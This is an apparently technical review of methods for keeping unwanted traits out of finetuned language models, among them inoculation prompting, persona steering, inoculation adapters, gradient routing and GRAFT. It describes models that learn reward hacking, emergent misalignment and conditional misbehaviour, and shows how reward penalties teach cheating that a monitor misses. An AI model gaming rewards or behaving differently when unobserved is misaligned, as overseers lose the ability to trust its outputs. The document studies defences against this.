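A developer can also bring out the unwanted behaviour by requesting it in the training prompts, then leaving the request out after training. This is called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary finetuning taught both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

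Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking, and eccentric tastes in art and music. The models kept the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt. For the code data, a prompt that described subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched prompt that did not mention errors failed. So the prompt's meaning mattered, and changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough by itself.

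Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. Afterwards, the prompt "You are Bob." reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals, so support for the explanation is uneven.

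Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training are better at preventing the model from learning it. In four cases, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the base version of Qwen2-7B cheat on coding tests, probably because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. Strong elicitation is therefore a useful guide to which prompts will work, but it can't fully explain why they do. The exact wording can also matter. In a sycophancy experiment, a prompt that told the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond".

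If the developer uses an inoculation prompt instead of a module, all learning goes into the same parameters, so there is nothing separate to delete. The model may also learn to misbehave when the prompt is present, which *Riché and Warncke* (2026) call conditionalisation. *Conditional misalignment* found that models trained with inoculation prompts still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts.

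Preventative steering does the same job inside the network. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a use of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. To find one, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. During finetuning, each activation h at a chosen layer becomes

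h + αv,

where v is the vector and α sets its strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the expected benefit: with the vector already pushing the model toward the trait, the weights need not shift in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer removes the vector.

The suppression is often only partial. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, the finetuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they were taught. With the strongest steering, they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

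Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 6% for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of this drop may only undo damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself. Steering against sycophancy had a small effect on refusals, and the direction varied. The attack success rate for Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the same model complied less with unsafe requests in another benchmark. Each figure comes from one run. General knowledge scores barely moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals.

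### Inoculation adapters

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) again uses a trained LoRA module, but keeps the base frozen throughout. The inoculation adapter, which is later discarded, first learns the unwanted trait from one dataset. The task adapter, which is kept, then learns from a different dataset that shows the wanted and unwanted traits together.

In the plain version, a layer computes

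Wx + B_D A_D x + B_K A_K x,

where D marks the frozen discarded module and K the kept one. Only A_K and B_K change during task training.

The gated version also learns when to use the discarded module, and how strongly:

Wx + B_D( g(x) ⊙ A_D x ) + B_K A_K x, with g(x) = σ(Vx + b).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At rank 32, the usual setting in these experiments, A_D x is a list of 32 numbers, and g(x) scales each one separately for every word or piece of a word. The gates start half open and train at 30 times the learning rate of the kept module, so they can settle before the kept module has learned much.

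The complementary-gated version applies the opposite setting to the kept module, replacing its part of the sum with

B_K( (1 − g(x)) ⊙ A_K x ).

In the complementary version, the kept module is weak where the discarded module is strong, and vice versa. After training, the developer deletes the discarded module and all the gates, so the kept module, which learned at reduced strength, runs at full strength in the released model.

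Riché and colleagues tested the three versions in nine setups. Setups E1 to E3 mainly test effectiveness, B1 to B3 also test for hidden triggers, and U1 to U3 use traits that a prompt cannot easily bring out.

| Setup | Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Stating levels of confidence | Poetic style |
| E2 | Llama-3.1-70B | Giving academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
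| E3 | OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| B1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Answering in French | Writing in capitals |
| B2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Answering in French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| B3 | Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| U1 | Llama-3.1-70B | Answering in French | Writing in a cipher |
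| U2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| U3 | Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

In every pair, the wanted trait has to spread beyond the training data too. Otherwise, a method could score well just by preventing all generalisation. Riché and colleagues compared their modules with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty on neutral text, and Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation finetuning, which removes unwanted directions from the activations during training.

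The KL penalty did worst overall, even though Riché and colleagues picked the best of three strengths for each setup. It holds the model close to its old behaviour on unrelated text, which gets in the way when the model is supposed to answer unrelated questions in French. The penalty had done well when Azarbal and colleagues taught a model bad medical advice, but they wanted the model to learn only that narrow task, an aim the penalty suits.

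### French without the bad advice

Setup B2 starts from a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, whose answers GPT-4.1 translated into French. Finetuning on this data teaches the model to answer in French and makes it broadly misaligned. To train the discarded module, Riché and colleagues took 5,000 general conversations from another dataset and had Qwen3-32B rewrite the assistant's answers to make them egregiously misaligned. These examples were unrelated to the sports data.

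They trained the discarded module for one pass through its examples, froze it, and trained the kept module for one pass through the French sports data. They then removed the discarded module and asked the finetuned model 48 general questions, ten times each. A judge model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and clearly harmful.

The plain and gated modules both reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the models used French about as much. The complementary-gated module performed about as well as prompting.

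### A cipher that no prompt can bring out

The unwanted trait in U1 is an ability that the model lacks. The task data consist of French answers written in a cipher, which shifts letter i of each word forward through the alphabet by

(7 + i) mod 21

places, counting the first letter as i = 0. In "oui", the o moves 7 places to v, the u moves 8 places and wraps around to c, and the i moves 9 places to r, which gives "vcr". The wanted trait is answering in French, with or without the cipher.

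An inoculation prompt can describe this rule in full, but Llama-3.1-70B cannot follow it reliably. The prompt therefore doesn't make the enciphered answers easier to predict, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. A trained module can make such answers easier to predict. Riché and colleagues trained one on about 48,000 enciphered answers from another source, then attached it while training the kept module on 50,000 enciphered French answers.

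After the discarded module was removed, the model answered in French without reliably using the cipher. This happened in all three versions, even though the task data contained no French words in ordinary spelling. The module had already supplied the cipher during training, so the main thing left to learn was French.

The cipher was hard to learn even with ordinary finetuning. The quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and just over 0.20 after 50,000. The modules therefore blocked an ability that ordinary finetuning had only begun to teach, and a skill that it teaches fully might be harder to block.

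In U2, the model refused to produce hate speech when the prompt asked for it, and prompting again failed to suppress hate speech. The model in U3 had never learned to follow instructions. Training the discarded module directly would have taught it both instruction following and sycophancy, and deleting it would have removed both. Riché and colleagues avoided this by first training a temporary module to follow instructions, then leaving it on while the discarded module learned sycophancy. All three versions suppressed hate speech, and they were the only methods that even partly suppressed sycophancy in U3.

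Preventative steering did well in two of these three setups, which must be U1 and U2. Its success with the cipher is puzzling because adding one constant vector can't encipher a text letter by letter, so the vector could not have produced the answers in advance. Supplying the behaviour is probably only part of how these methods work.

### Does the module have to hold the right trait?

The kept module might learn to misbehave only when some other module is present, whatever that module contains. Deleting the discarded module would then hide the behaviour by removing the condition that triggers it. Riché and colleagues tested this by replacing the discarded module with two kinds of substitute in all nine setups.

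One substitute for the real module contained random numbers, scaled to match its overall size. After training with this substitute, the model showed the unwanted trait about as strongly as after ordinary finetuning, so attaching an arbitrary module and removing it later is not enough to prevent the trait.

The other substitute had learned an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals in a setup where the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. It suppressed the unwanted trait clearly less than the right module did, but in several setups it suppressed it more than training with no module did, and it also weakened the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues suspect that conditionalisation is the cause. Conditionalisation may also explain some of the right module's effect, but the gap between the two modules shows that a module's content matters a great deal.

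Task training also gives some direct evidence for the intended mechanism. In most setups, the loss started lower with the discarded module attached, so the module was already improving predictions of the data.

A related question is how closely the module's training data must match the task. Riché and colleagues measured this with

suppression strength = (U_harmful − U_method) / (U_harmful − U_base),

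where U is how much of the unwanted trait a model shows after ordinary finetuning on the mixed data, after the method in question, or before any finetuning. If ordinary finetuning raised a trait from 0% to 50% and a method held it to 10%, the strength would be 40/50, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the method prevented the whole increase, and 0 means that it prevented none.

The six E and B setups included a second discarded module, trained on the same user messages as the task data but with the answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. It did not suppress the trait significantly more than the module trained on unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore prepare one module for a trait and reuse it for many tasks. The result is also more convincing evidence for the method than Zhou and colleagues' test, which used harmful data from a single collection. However, all the unrelated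 datasets were very varied, and nobody has yet tested how much that variety matters.

### Stronger suppression, weaker learning

Averaged over the nine setups, no version of the module was best at both suppressing unwanted traits and keeping wanted ones. The plain module was among the strongest at suppression, but it kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted ones. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary finetuning, but suppressed unwanted traits only about as well as steering.

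The toy layer would predict some loss of the wanted trait if the discarded module contains a little of that trait or disturbs the model in ways that the kept module has to correct. Gates let training turn the discarded module down where it doesn't help. But training sets the gates only to lower the training loss, which doesn't identify the unwanted trait. The complementary version's high retention may also arise simply because its kept module becomes stronger once the gates are removed. In three of the nine setups, its answers were less coherent than those of models finetuned on clean data. The plain and gated versions showed no such drop in coherence.

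After training with the plain module, prompts that merely resembled a request for the bad behaviour triggered it much less often than after inoculation prompting. The gated versions partly lost this advantage too, because more such prompts triggered the behaviour, especially with the complementary version.

It is hard to tell how much better these modules are than the alternatives. Riché and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that the confidence intervals around their averages are wide. Results varied a lot between setups. For the misalignment tests, the intervals within each setup are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if 480 answers to 48 questions were independent. Also, when a method makes the unwanted trait worse than ordinary finetuning does, the averages count it as no worse, on the grounds that a developer could choose not to use it.

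The comparison was not set up to favour the new method. In the four misalignment setups, prompting and steering each got the best result from three candidate prompts, whereas Riché and colleagues trained one discarded module per setup and did not select it by its results. Tan had tried the idea earlier without success, and the paper leaves out those attempts. There is good evidence that the method works across several kinds of trait and model. Its advantage over prompting is clearest where the prompt can't bring out the behaviour.

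All nine setups used fixed text examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and a prompt that asks for cheating can make it try cheating more often. An attached module could presumably have the same effect. Riché and colleagues cite one encouraging result for prompts from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. Riché and colleagues don't report a comparable test for modules.

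### Faces without the pose

Image generation offers a separate test of the principle, with traits that are easier to measure. Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, trained modules that let an image generator draw a particular person from a reference photo. The usual method trains the generator to reproduce that photo, so the module learns to copy everything in it, including the pose and expression. A user who asks for a snarling portrait may then get the smile from the reference photo.

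Goyal and colleagues write the photo X as the product of a target T, here the person's identity, and confounding factors C, such as pose. They attach a frozen module S that supplies C and train the new module A to minimise

L( G(A(X), S(C)), X ),

where G is the generator and L measures the difference between its output and the photo. After training they remove S, and the text prompt decides the pose again. In their main version, S is a ControlNet, an existing kind of module that makes a generator follow a given pose. It receives the actual pose and expression in each training photo, which is much more precise than a general tendency toward some trait.

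They compared each result with an image of what the generator would normally draw. With ordinary training, the angle of the head differed by 16.1 degrees on average. Supplying the pose during training cut this to 12.7 degrees and raised the similarity of facial expressions from 0.35 to 0.58. The faces resembled the reference person almost as closely as with ordinary training (0.712 against 0.715). In a version that worked from the whole body, the average error in the position of body points fell from 167 to 138 pixels, and resemblance improved slightly.

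In another version, closer to inoculation adapters, Goyal and colleagues first trained a LoRA module on the photo collection to absorb its general look, then froze it while the identity module learned. This also brought the pose and image quality closer to what the generator would normally produce, but face similarity fell from 0.715 to 0.671. The LoRA module learned from the same kind of portraits the identity module needed, so it may have absorbed some of what makes a face recognisable. The ControlNet had much less opportunity to do that because it received only pose and expression.

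## How can training direct unwanted learning into a module that will be discarded?

An inoculation adapter needs examples of the unwanted behaviour before the main training starts. These are hard to get for reinforcement learning, because the model discovers ways to cheat during training that nobody may have predicted. Gradient routing instead trains the kept and discarded modules at the same time, using a label on each training example to determine which module may learn from it. GRAFT applies this to a pair of adapters on a frozen base. Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT's discarded module as an inoculation adapter that forms during finetuning.

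### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method for networks trained from scratch. It changes backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. If a value v inside the network feeds into later values u, ordinary backpropagation gives

∂L/∂v = Σ_u (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v).

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which the developer sets for each connection and each training example:

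∂L/∂v = Σ_u α_(v,u) (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v).

If every weight α is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the example's gradient through that connection, and other values make the gradient larger or smaller. The weights apply only in the backward pass, so the whole network still produces the output and the loss is unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues built a removal method on this, called Expand, Route, Ablate. In one test, they trained a model with 28 million parameters to write children's stories, but wanted the final model to be bad at predicting stories about forests. They first added neurons to chosen layers of the network. They counted any story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland" as a forest story, which covered a fifth of the data. On selected words in those stories, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in the chosen layers, sometimes to below zero, so that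 the new neurons did most of the learning. All other stories updated the network as usual. After training, they deleted the new neurons and finetuned the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

This worked even when Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories. They attribute this to absorption, the proposed tendency of unlabelled examples to update the part of the network that already specialises in them.

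Some kinds of structure are harder to impose. The network that learned to redraw the digits 0 to 4 and could then also redraw 5 to 9 comes from the same paper. Cloud and colleagues split its internal code of 32 numbers, routing 0 to 4 into one half and 5 to 9 into the other. A new decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. However, the split needed a heavy penalty on the size of the code. In a post also called *Gradient Routing*, the team explains that such networks tend strongly to share features between digits, so any method of separating them has to counteract that tendency.

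The experiment closest to GRAFT used reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and an episode ended when it reached either of two squares, one marked with a diamond and the other with a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to diamonds, but they could tell the two apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares they could check. The agent's network had two submodules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When an episode ended on a square the researchers could check, only the matching submodule learned from it. The other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers steered the agent by switching on only the diamond submodule.

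With 5% of squares open to checking, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. A second agent lost reward for reaching ghosts that the researchers could see. It learned to avoid those ghosts, but to walk to the nearest ghost when the researchers couldn't see it. Penalising only what a monitor catches risks teaching this behaviour, which gradient routing avoids, according to the post. However, the grid was a very simple test, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs the network to behave coherently after the deletion, which it won't always do.

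### Blocking parameters instead of signals

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) and GRAFT block them at the parameters instead.

A chain with two parameters shows the difference between blocking gradients at an activation and blocking them at the parameters. The input x = 1 is multiplied by a parameter u = 1 to give the activation h = ux = 1, which is multiplied by a parameter w = 1 to give the output wh = 1. Suppose the gradient of the loss at the output is −1, so raising the output would lower the loss. The gradient for w is then −1 × h = −1, and the gradient for u is −1 × w × x = −1. Blocking the gradient at h protects u, but w still changes because it comes after h. Blocking at h also stops gradients from reaching earlier parts of the network that feed into u, including parts that were supposed to learn from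 this example. Blocking at the parameters means computing every gradient normally and then setting the gradients for u and w to zero. This protects both parameters, and earlier parts of the network still receive the correct gradients.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with the goal of removing its Spanish. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads for Spanish. Blocking at the parameters removed more Spanish and damaged English less than the other method, whatever share of the Spanish stories they left unlabelled.

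A routing rule can let some of the unwanted learning reach the main network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, which uses routing during pretraining. GRAM adds a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the virology module is active alongside the main network. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the main network only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the experiments with 800 million parameters. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the main network after the module is removed.

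### One training step in GRAFT

GRAFT begins with a frozen base and two MLP adapters of the same size, neither of which has any effect at first. The developer also needs a target environment, which sets the tasks and may reward cheating, an anchor environment, which ideally can't be cheated, and a monitor. Each step of training goes like this:

1. The model attempts tasks in the target environment with both modules on.
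2. The model attempts tasks in the anchor environment with only the kept module on.
3. The monitor flags the target attempts in which it detects cheating.
4. The algorithm turns the reward for each attempt into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.
5. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each module, using different weights for different attempts.
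6. The optimiser updates both modules. The base stays fixed.

These are the weights in the fifth step:

| Attempt | Modules on | Weight for the kept module | Weight for the discarded module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unflagged | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Target, flagged | Both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | Kept only | 1 | None, because it is off |

As formulas, the two gradients are

G_K = (1/N) ∇_K [ L(unflagged) + 0 · L(flagged) + L(anchor) ]

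G_D = (1/N) ∇_D [ L(unflagged) + 2 · L(flagged) ],

where K stands for the kept module and D for the discarded one, L adds up the losses of the attempts in brackets, and N is the total number of attempts. When training ends, the developer deploys the base with the kept module alone.

The monitor misses some cheating, and the attempts it misses update both modules at full weight. GRAFT therefore guarantees only that the attempts the monitor flags never update the kept module directly. Flagged attempts can still affect it indirectly, because they train the discarded module, which is switched on while the kept module learns and so changes what the kept module has to correct.

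GRAFT also works without rewards, on a fixed set of written examples. The flagged examples then come from a labelled set of bad behaviour, and training uses the usual next-word prediction loss and skips the fourth step.

Routing adds fairly little computation. A simple implementation needs separate passes through the network for attempts that follow different rules, but Ward and colleagues expect this overhead to approach zero in large models, which usually process only a few examples at a time. An attempt then takes about as much computation as in ordinary training with the same number of adapter parameters. Their runs on Qwen3-8B took two to four hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

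### Why flagged attempts count double

Blocking a flagged attempt from updating one module removes about half of the attempt's effect on the model, so Ward and colleagues double the other half.

Suppose a batch contains four target attempts and no anchor attempts. Three are unflagged and have a gradient of 1. The fourth is flagged and has a gradient of 3. For simplicity, each module has one parameter, and each attempt's gradient is the same for both modules.

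| | Kept module | Discarded module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | (1+1+1+3)/4 = 1.5 | (1+1+1+3)/4 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Routing without doubling | (1+1+1+0)/4 = 0.75 | (1+1+1+3)/4 = 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Routing with doubling | (1+1+1+0)/4 = 0.75 | (1+1+1+6)/4 = 2.25 | 3 |

Without doubling, the flagged attempt contributes 0.75 to the total instead of the 1.5 it contributes in ordinary training. The full model, with both modules on, would then learn half as much from cheating that the monitor catches as from cheating that it misses. The monitor would act as a weak reward penalty, and training would push the model somewhat toward cheating that the monitor misses. With doubling, the full model learns equally from both kinds of cheating.

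The correction is exact only if both modules respond equally to each attempt, as in the table. Two real adapters start from different random values and soon diverge, so the correction is at best right on average. It also assumes the modules have the same number of parameters. Ward and colleagues expect GRAFT to work with modules of unequal size, but they haven't tested this.

### GRPO and its baseline

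GRAFT's reinforcement learning experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. For each task, the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in the Qwen3-8B experiments. GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The average serves as a baseline, a reference point for judging whether a reward is good.

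The loss for a single attempt o with advantage a is

ℓ = −(1/|o|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_t a, clip(ρ_t) a ) − β D_t ].

The sum runs over the attempt's tokens, and |o| is their number. The ratio ρ_t compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping keeps this ratio within a narrow band (0.8 to 1.28 for Qwen3-8B) so that training doesn't push a token's probability much further based on one attempt. D_t estimates how far the model has moved from the base, with both modules off. Its weight β was 0.05 for the smallest model and 0 for Qwen3-8B.

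Attempts affect each other only through the advantages. The algorithm treats the advantages as fixed once it has computed them, and the loss for the batch is a sum with one term per attempt, so GRAFT can send the gradient of each attempt to different modules.

Routing can make the baseline too high for the kept module. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero. But the kept module learns only from the unflagged attempts, and flagged attempts tend to have high rewards, since cheating spreads only when it is rewarded. They raise the average that honest attempts are compared with, so the advantages the kept module learns from tend to add up to less than zero.

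Suppose a group has two unflagged attempts with rewards of 0 and 1, and two flagged attempts that each earned 1. The ordinary mean is 0.75. Before scaling, the unflagged attempts get advantages of −0.75 and +0.25, which sum to −0.5, so training discourages the failure in the kept module three times as strongly as it encourages the honest success. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the mean, which becomes 0.5. The unflagged attempts now get −0.5 and +0.5, which sum to zero, and each flagged attempt gets +0.5. GRAFT still computes the standard deviation from all four attempts.

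Ward and colleagues report that the ordinary baseline made the kept module less stable when it ran alone. A short calculation suggests a further reason to change it. Let P be the probability that an attempt at some task goes unflagged, and let S be the part of the expected reward that comes from unflagged attempts, so that an unflagged attempt earns S/P on average. Leaving aside scaling and clipping, a baseline of b pushes the kept module, on average, in the direction

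∇S − b∇P = P∇(S/P) − (b − S/P)∇P.

GRAFT's baseline estimates S/P. If b equals S/P, the second term is zero, so the kept module learns to make unflagged attempts score better, with no direct pressure to make flagged attempts more or less common. If flagged attempts raise the ordinary baseline above S/P, the second term pushes P down. This trains the kept module toward behaviour that the monitor flags, even though the module never learns from a flagged attempt.

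For the model as a whole, the change should make little difference on average. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't alter the expected gradient, because raising the probability of one attempt lowers the probability of others. Ward and colleagues note that this is only approximately true here. An unflagged attempt's reward is included in the mean that is subtracted from it, which multiplies its advantage by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of unflagged attempts in the group. A flagged attempt's reward isn't included, so its advantage doesn't shrink. If a group has only one unflagged attempt, that attempt's reward equals the mean, so its advantage is zero and the kept module learns nothing from the group. If the monitor flags the entire group, GRAFT uses the ordinary mean.

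### A label that never changes the reward

The monitor affects the baseline and the destination of each gradient, but not the reward for any attempt in the target environment. This matters in one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, where a model answers simple questions and the reward includes an unintended bonus of 0.1 for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor catches "actually" but not "indeed". The table treats four possible answers to a question about a banana's colour as one group, and compares GRAFT with ordinary GRPO that deducts 2 from the reward for a flagged answer. The advantages are again before scaling.

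| Answer | Flagged | Reward | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage in GRAFT | Updated in GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | No | 1.0 | 1.175 | −0.05 | Both modules |
| Actually yellow | Yes | 1.1 | −0.725 | 0.05 | Discarded module |
| Indeed yellow | No | 1.1 | 1.275 | 0.05 | Both modules |
| Actually green | Yes | 0.1 | −1.725 | −0.95 | Discarded module |

With the penalty, "indeed yellow" has the highest advantage and "actually yellow" has a negative one, so training pushes a model that had been saying "actually" towards "indeed", which the monitor misses. In GRAFT, the two get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the switch. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, reward penalties taught models to cheat in ways the monitor missed, and GRAFT mostly avoided this.

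The table also shows a weakness. The answer with "indeed" updates the kept module, and its advantage in this group is higher than the plain answer's. So the kept module gets a small push toward undetected cheating, and nothing in the weights prevents it. GRAFT depends on other effects to keep that push small. If the full model already earns the bonus by saying "actually", it may rarely say "indeed". The discarded module may also make "indeed" likely enough that there is little left to learn, as in inoculation, or it may absorb most of the update.

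### An optimiser that respects the weights

The weights of 0 and 2 would have much less effect with an ordinary optimiser. Ward and colleagues train with AdamW, a version of Adam, which most developers use for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). The step it takes is proportional to

m / √v.

Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar for parameters with large and small gradients. It also cancels any constant multiplier on a parameter's gradients. If routing doubles every gradient a parameter receives, m doubles and v quadruples, so √v also doubles and the step stays the same.

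In the batch of four attempts, routing gave the kept module a gradient of 0.75 and the discarded module 2.25. If every batch were like this one, Adam would settle at m = √v = 0.75 for the kept module and m = √v = 2.25 for the discarded one. Both steps would be 1, the same size as without routing. The flagged attempt would still be blocked from the kept module, but Adam would make that module's steps on the remaining attempts bigger. The problem gets worse as cheating becomes more common, because if the monitor flags nearly everything, the few remaining attempts produce a small, noisy gradient for the kept module, which Adam would enlarge to full size.

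GRAFT computes m from the routed gradient and v from the unrouted one, which is the gradient each module would have received with all its weights set to 1:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)Ḡ².

Here G is the routed gradient, Ḡ is the unrouted one, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. In the example, Ḡ is 1.5 for both modules. The kept module takes a step of 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 and the discarded module a step of 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. The total is 2, as it would be without routing, and the discarded module moves three times as far, as the weights intended. (With anchor attempts in the batch, Ḡ for each module averages over the attempts made while that module was on.)

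GRAM solves a different optimiser problem by giving each set of parameters its own AdamW, a practice Roland and colleagues take from Shilov and colleagues. Adam keeps moving a parameter for a while after its gradient drops to zero, because m is a running average of past gradients. A single optimiser would therefore keep changing the virology module during batches about something else, but a separate one can skip those batches.

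### Anchor updates

Attempts in the target environment train the two modules together, but the developer deploys only one. Those attempts don't directly test whether the kept module works by itself. It might have come to depend on the discarded module for something, such as the correct format for an answer.

Cloud and colleagues encountered this problem in a larger experiment with Expand, Route, Ablate. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology into part of a model with 700 million parameters, then deleted that part. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. Most of this was general damage to a model that had never run without the deleted part. After some more finetuning, the loss on general text was only 0.03 above its original level.

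Anchor updates train the kept module as it will be deployed. The discarded module is off while the model makes the anchor attempts and while the algorithm computes their gradients, so only the kept module learns from them. These attempts use standard GRPO, including the ordinary group mean. Without the target attempts, the procedure would be normal training of a single adapter in the anchor environment.

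Shilov and colleagues did something similar during pretraining. When they were confident that a text was unrelated to the knowledge they wanted to remove, they trained on it with the set-aside parameters at zero. They did this for a quarter of the English stories and let the rest update the whole model. GRAM trains its main network with all the modules off for most batches of general text. In the remaining batches, 20% in the 800-million-parameter experiments, it switches on one module at random so that the main network learns to work both with and without an active module.

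The source of the anchor attempts matters more in reinforcement learning. If the kept module cheats in an anchor attempt and earns a high reward, it will cheat more often in later attempts, and the habit can feed on itself. Ward and colleagues therefore look for an anchor environment where cheating doesn't pay. They chose a different one for each type of experiment:

| Experiment | Source of anchor updates | Share of training |
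|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic puzzles with code | Medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises | 64 of 1,088 attempts per step |
| SmolLM2-135M, six toy environments | The same environment, with a reward penalty on flagged attempts | 128 of 640 attempts per step |
| Qwen3-32B, written examples of coding tasks | A random sample of the unlabelled examples | 1% of the unlabelled examples |

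In the last experiment, about 44% of the unlabelled examples contained cheating, so some of the anchor examples did too. Ward and colleagues consider this tolerable because the examples are fixed in advance, so a kept module that learns a little cheating from them can't add more cheating to its own training data.

The monitor affects the reward only in the toy environments, where anchor attempts that it flags lose 2 points. This gives the kept module some incentive to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because only a fifth of the attempts carry the penalty. For such a small model, they had trouble designing a separate anchor environment that differed from the target but was close enough for skills to carry over. A developer with a complicated real task may have the same trouble. Leaving out anchor updates badly hurt the kept module in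 some toy environments but made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B.

### Why MLP adapters and not LoRA

Inoculation adapters can use LoRA for both modules because the two train at different times. GRAFT trains its modules together, and Ward and colleagues chose MLP adapters for it because LoRA modules separated the behaviours less well. They give no figures for this comparison and prove only part of their explanation.

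The proof covers two free matrices added to W. The loss depends only on their sum, so both receive the same gradient on every unrouted example, whatever they already contain. A module that has specialised in cheating therefore gets no larger share of the next update than the other module.

It follows that only flagged examples can make the modules differ. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent without anchor updates, and the unflagged examples together change the sum of the two matrices by U, while the flagged ones change it by F. Both modules receive equal shares of U. The discarded module receives all of F. Training ends with

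kept module: U/2

discarded module: U/2 + F.

Absorption is impossible in this case. Discarding the module removes everything learned directly from flagged cheating, half of the wanted skill, and half of any cheating the monitor missed.

The proof doesn't extend to real LoRA modules, because each is a product of two smaller matrices (B₁A₁ for the first module) rather than a free matrix. If δ is the gradient at the layer's output and x is its input, the gradient for B₁ is δ(A₁x)ᵀ and the gradient for A₁ is B₁ᵀδxᵀ. Both depend on the module's current contents, so two modules with different contents generally receive different updates. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker drift toward similar contents at low rank, but this is conjecture. The poorer results with LoRA are consistent with it but could have another cause.

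The start of training gives the conjecture some support. B₁ and B₂ begin at zero, so the A matrices don't change in the first step. After a step of size η on the input x, module i adds

−η δ (A_i x · A_i x′)

to the output for another input x′. When the rank is high, two random matrices A₁ and A₂ give nearly the same value for A_i x · A_i x′, and the modules start out almost identical in what they do. At a low rank they differ more by chance.

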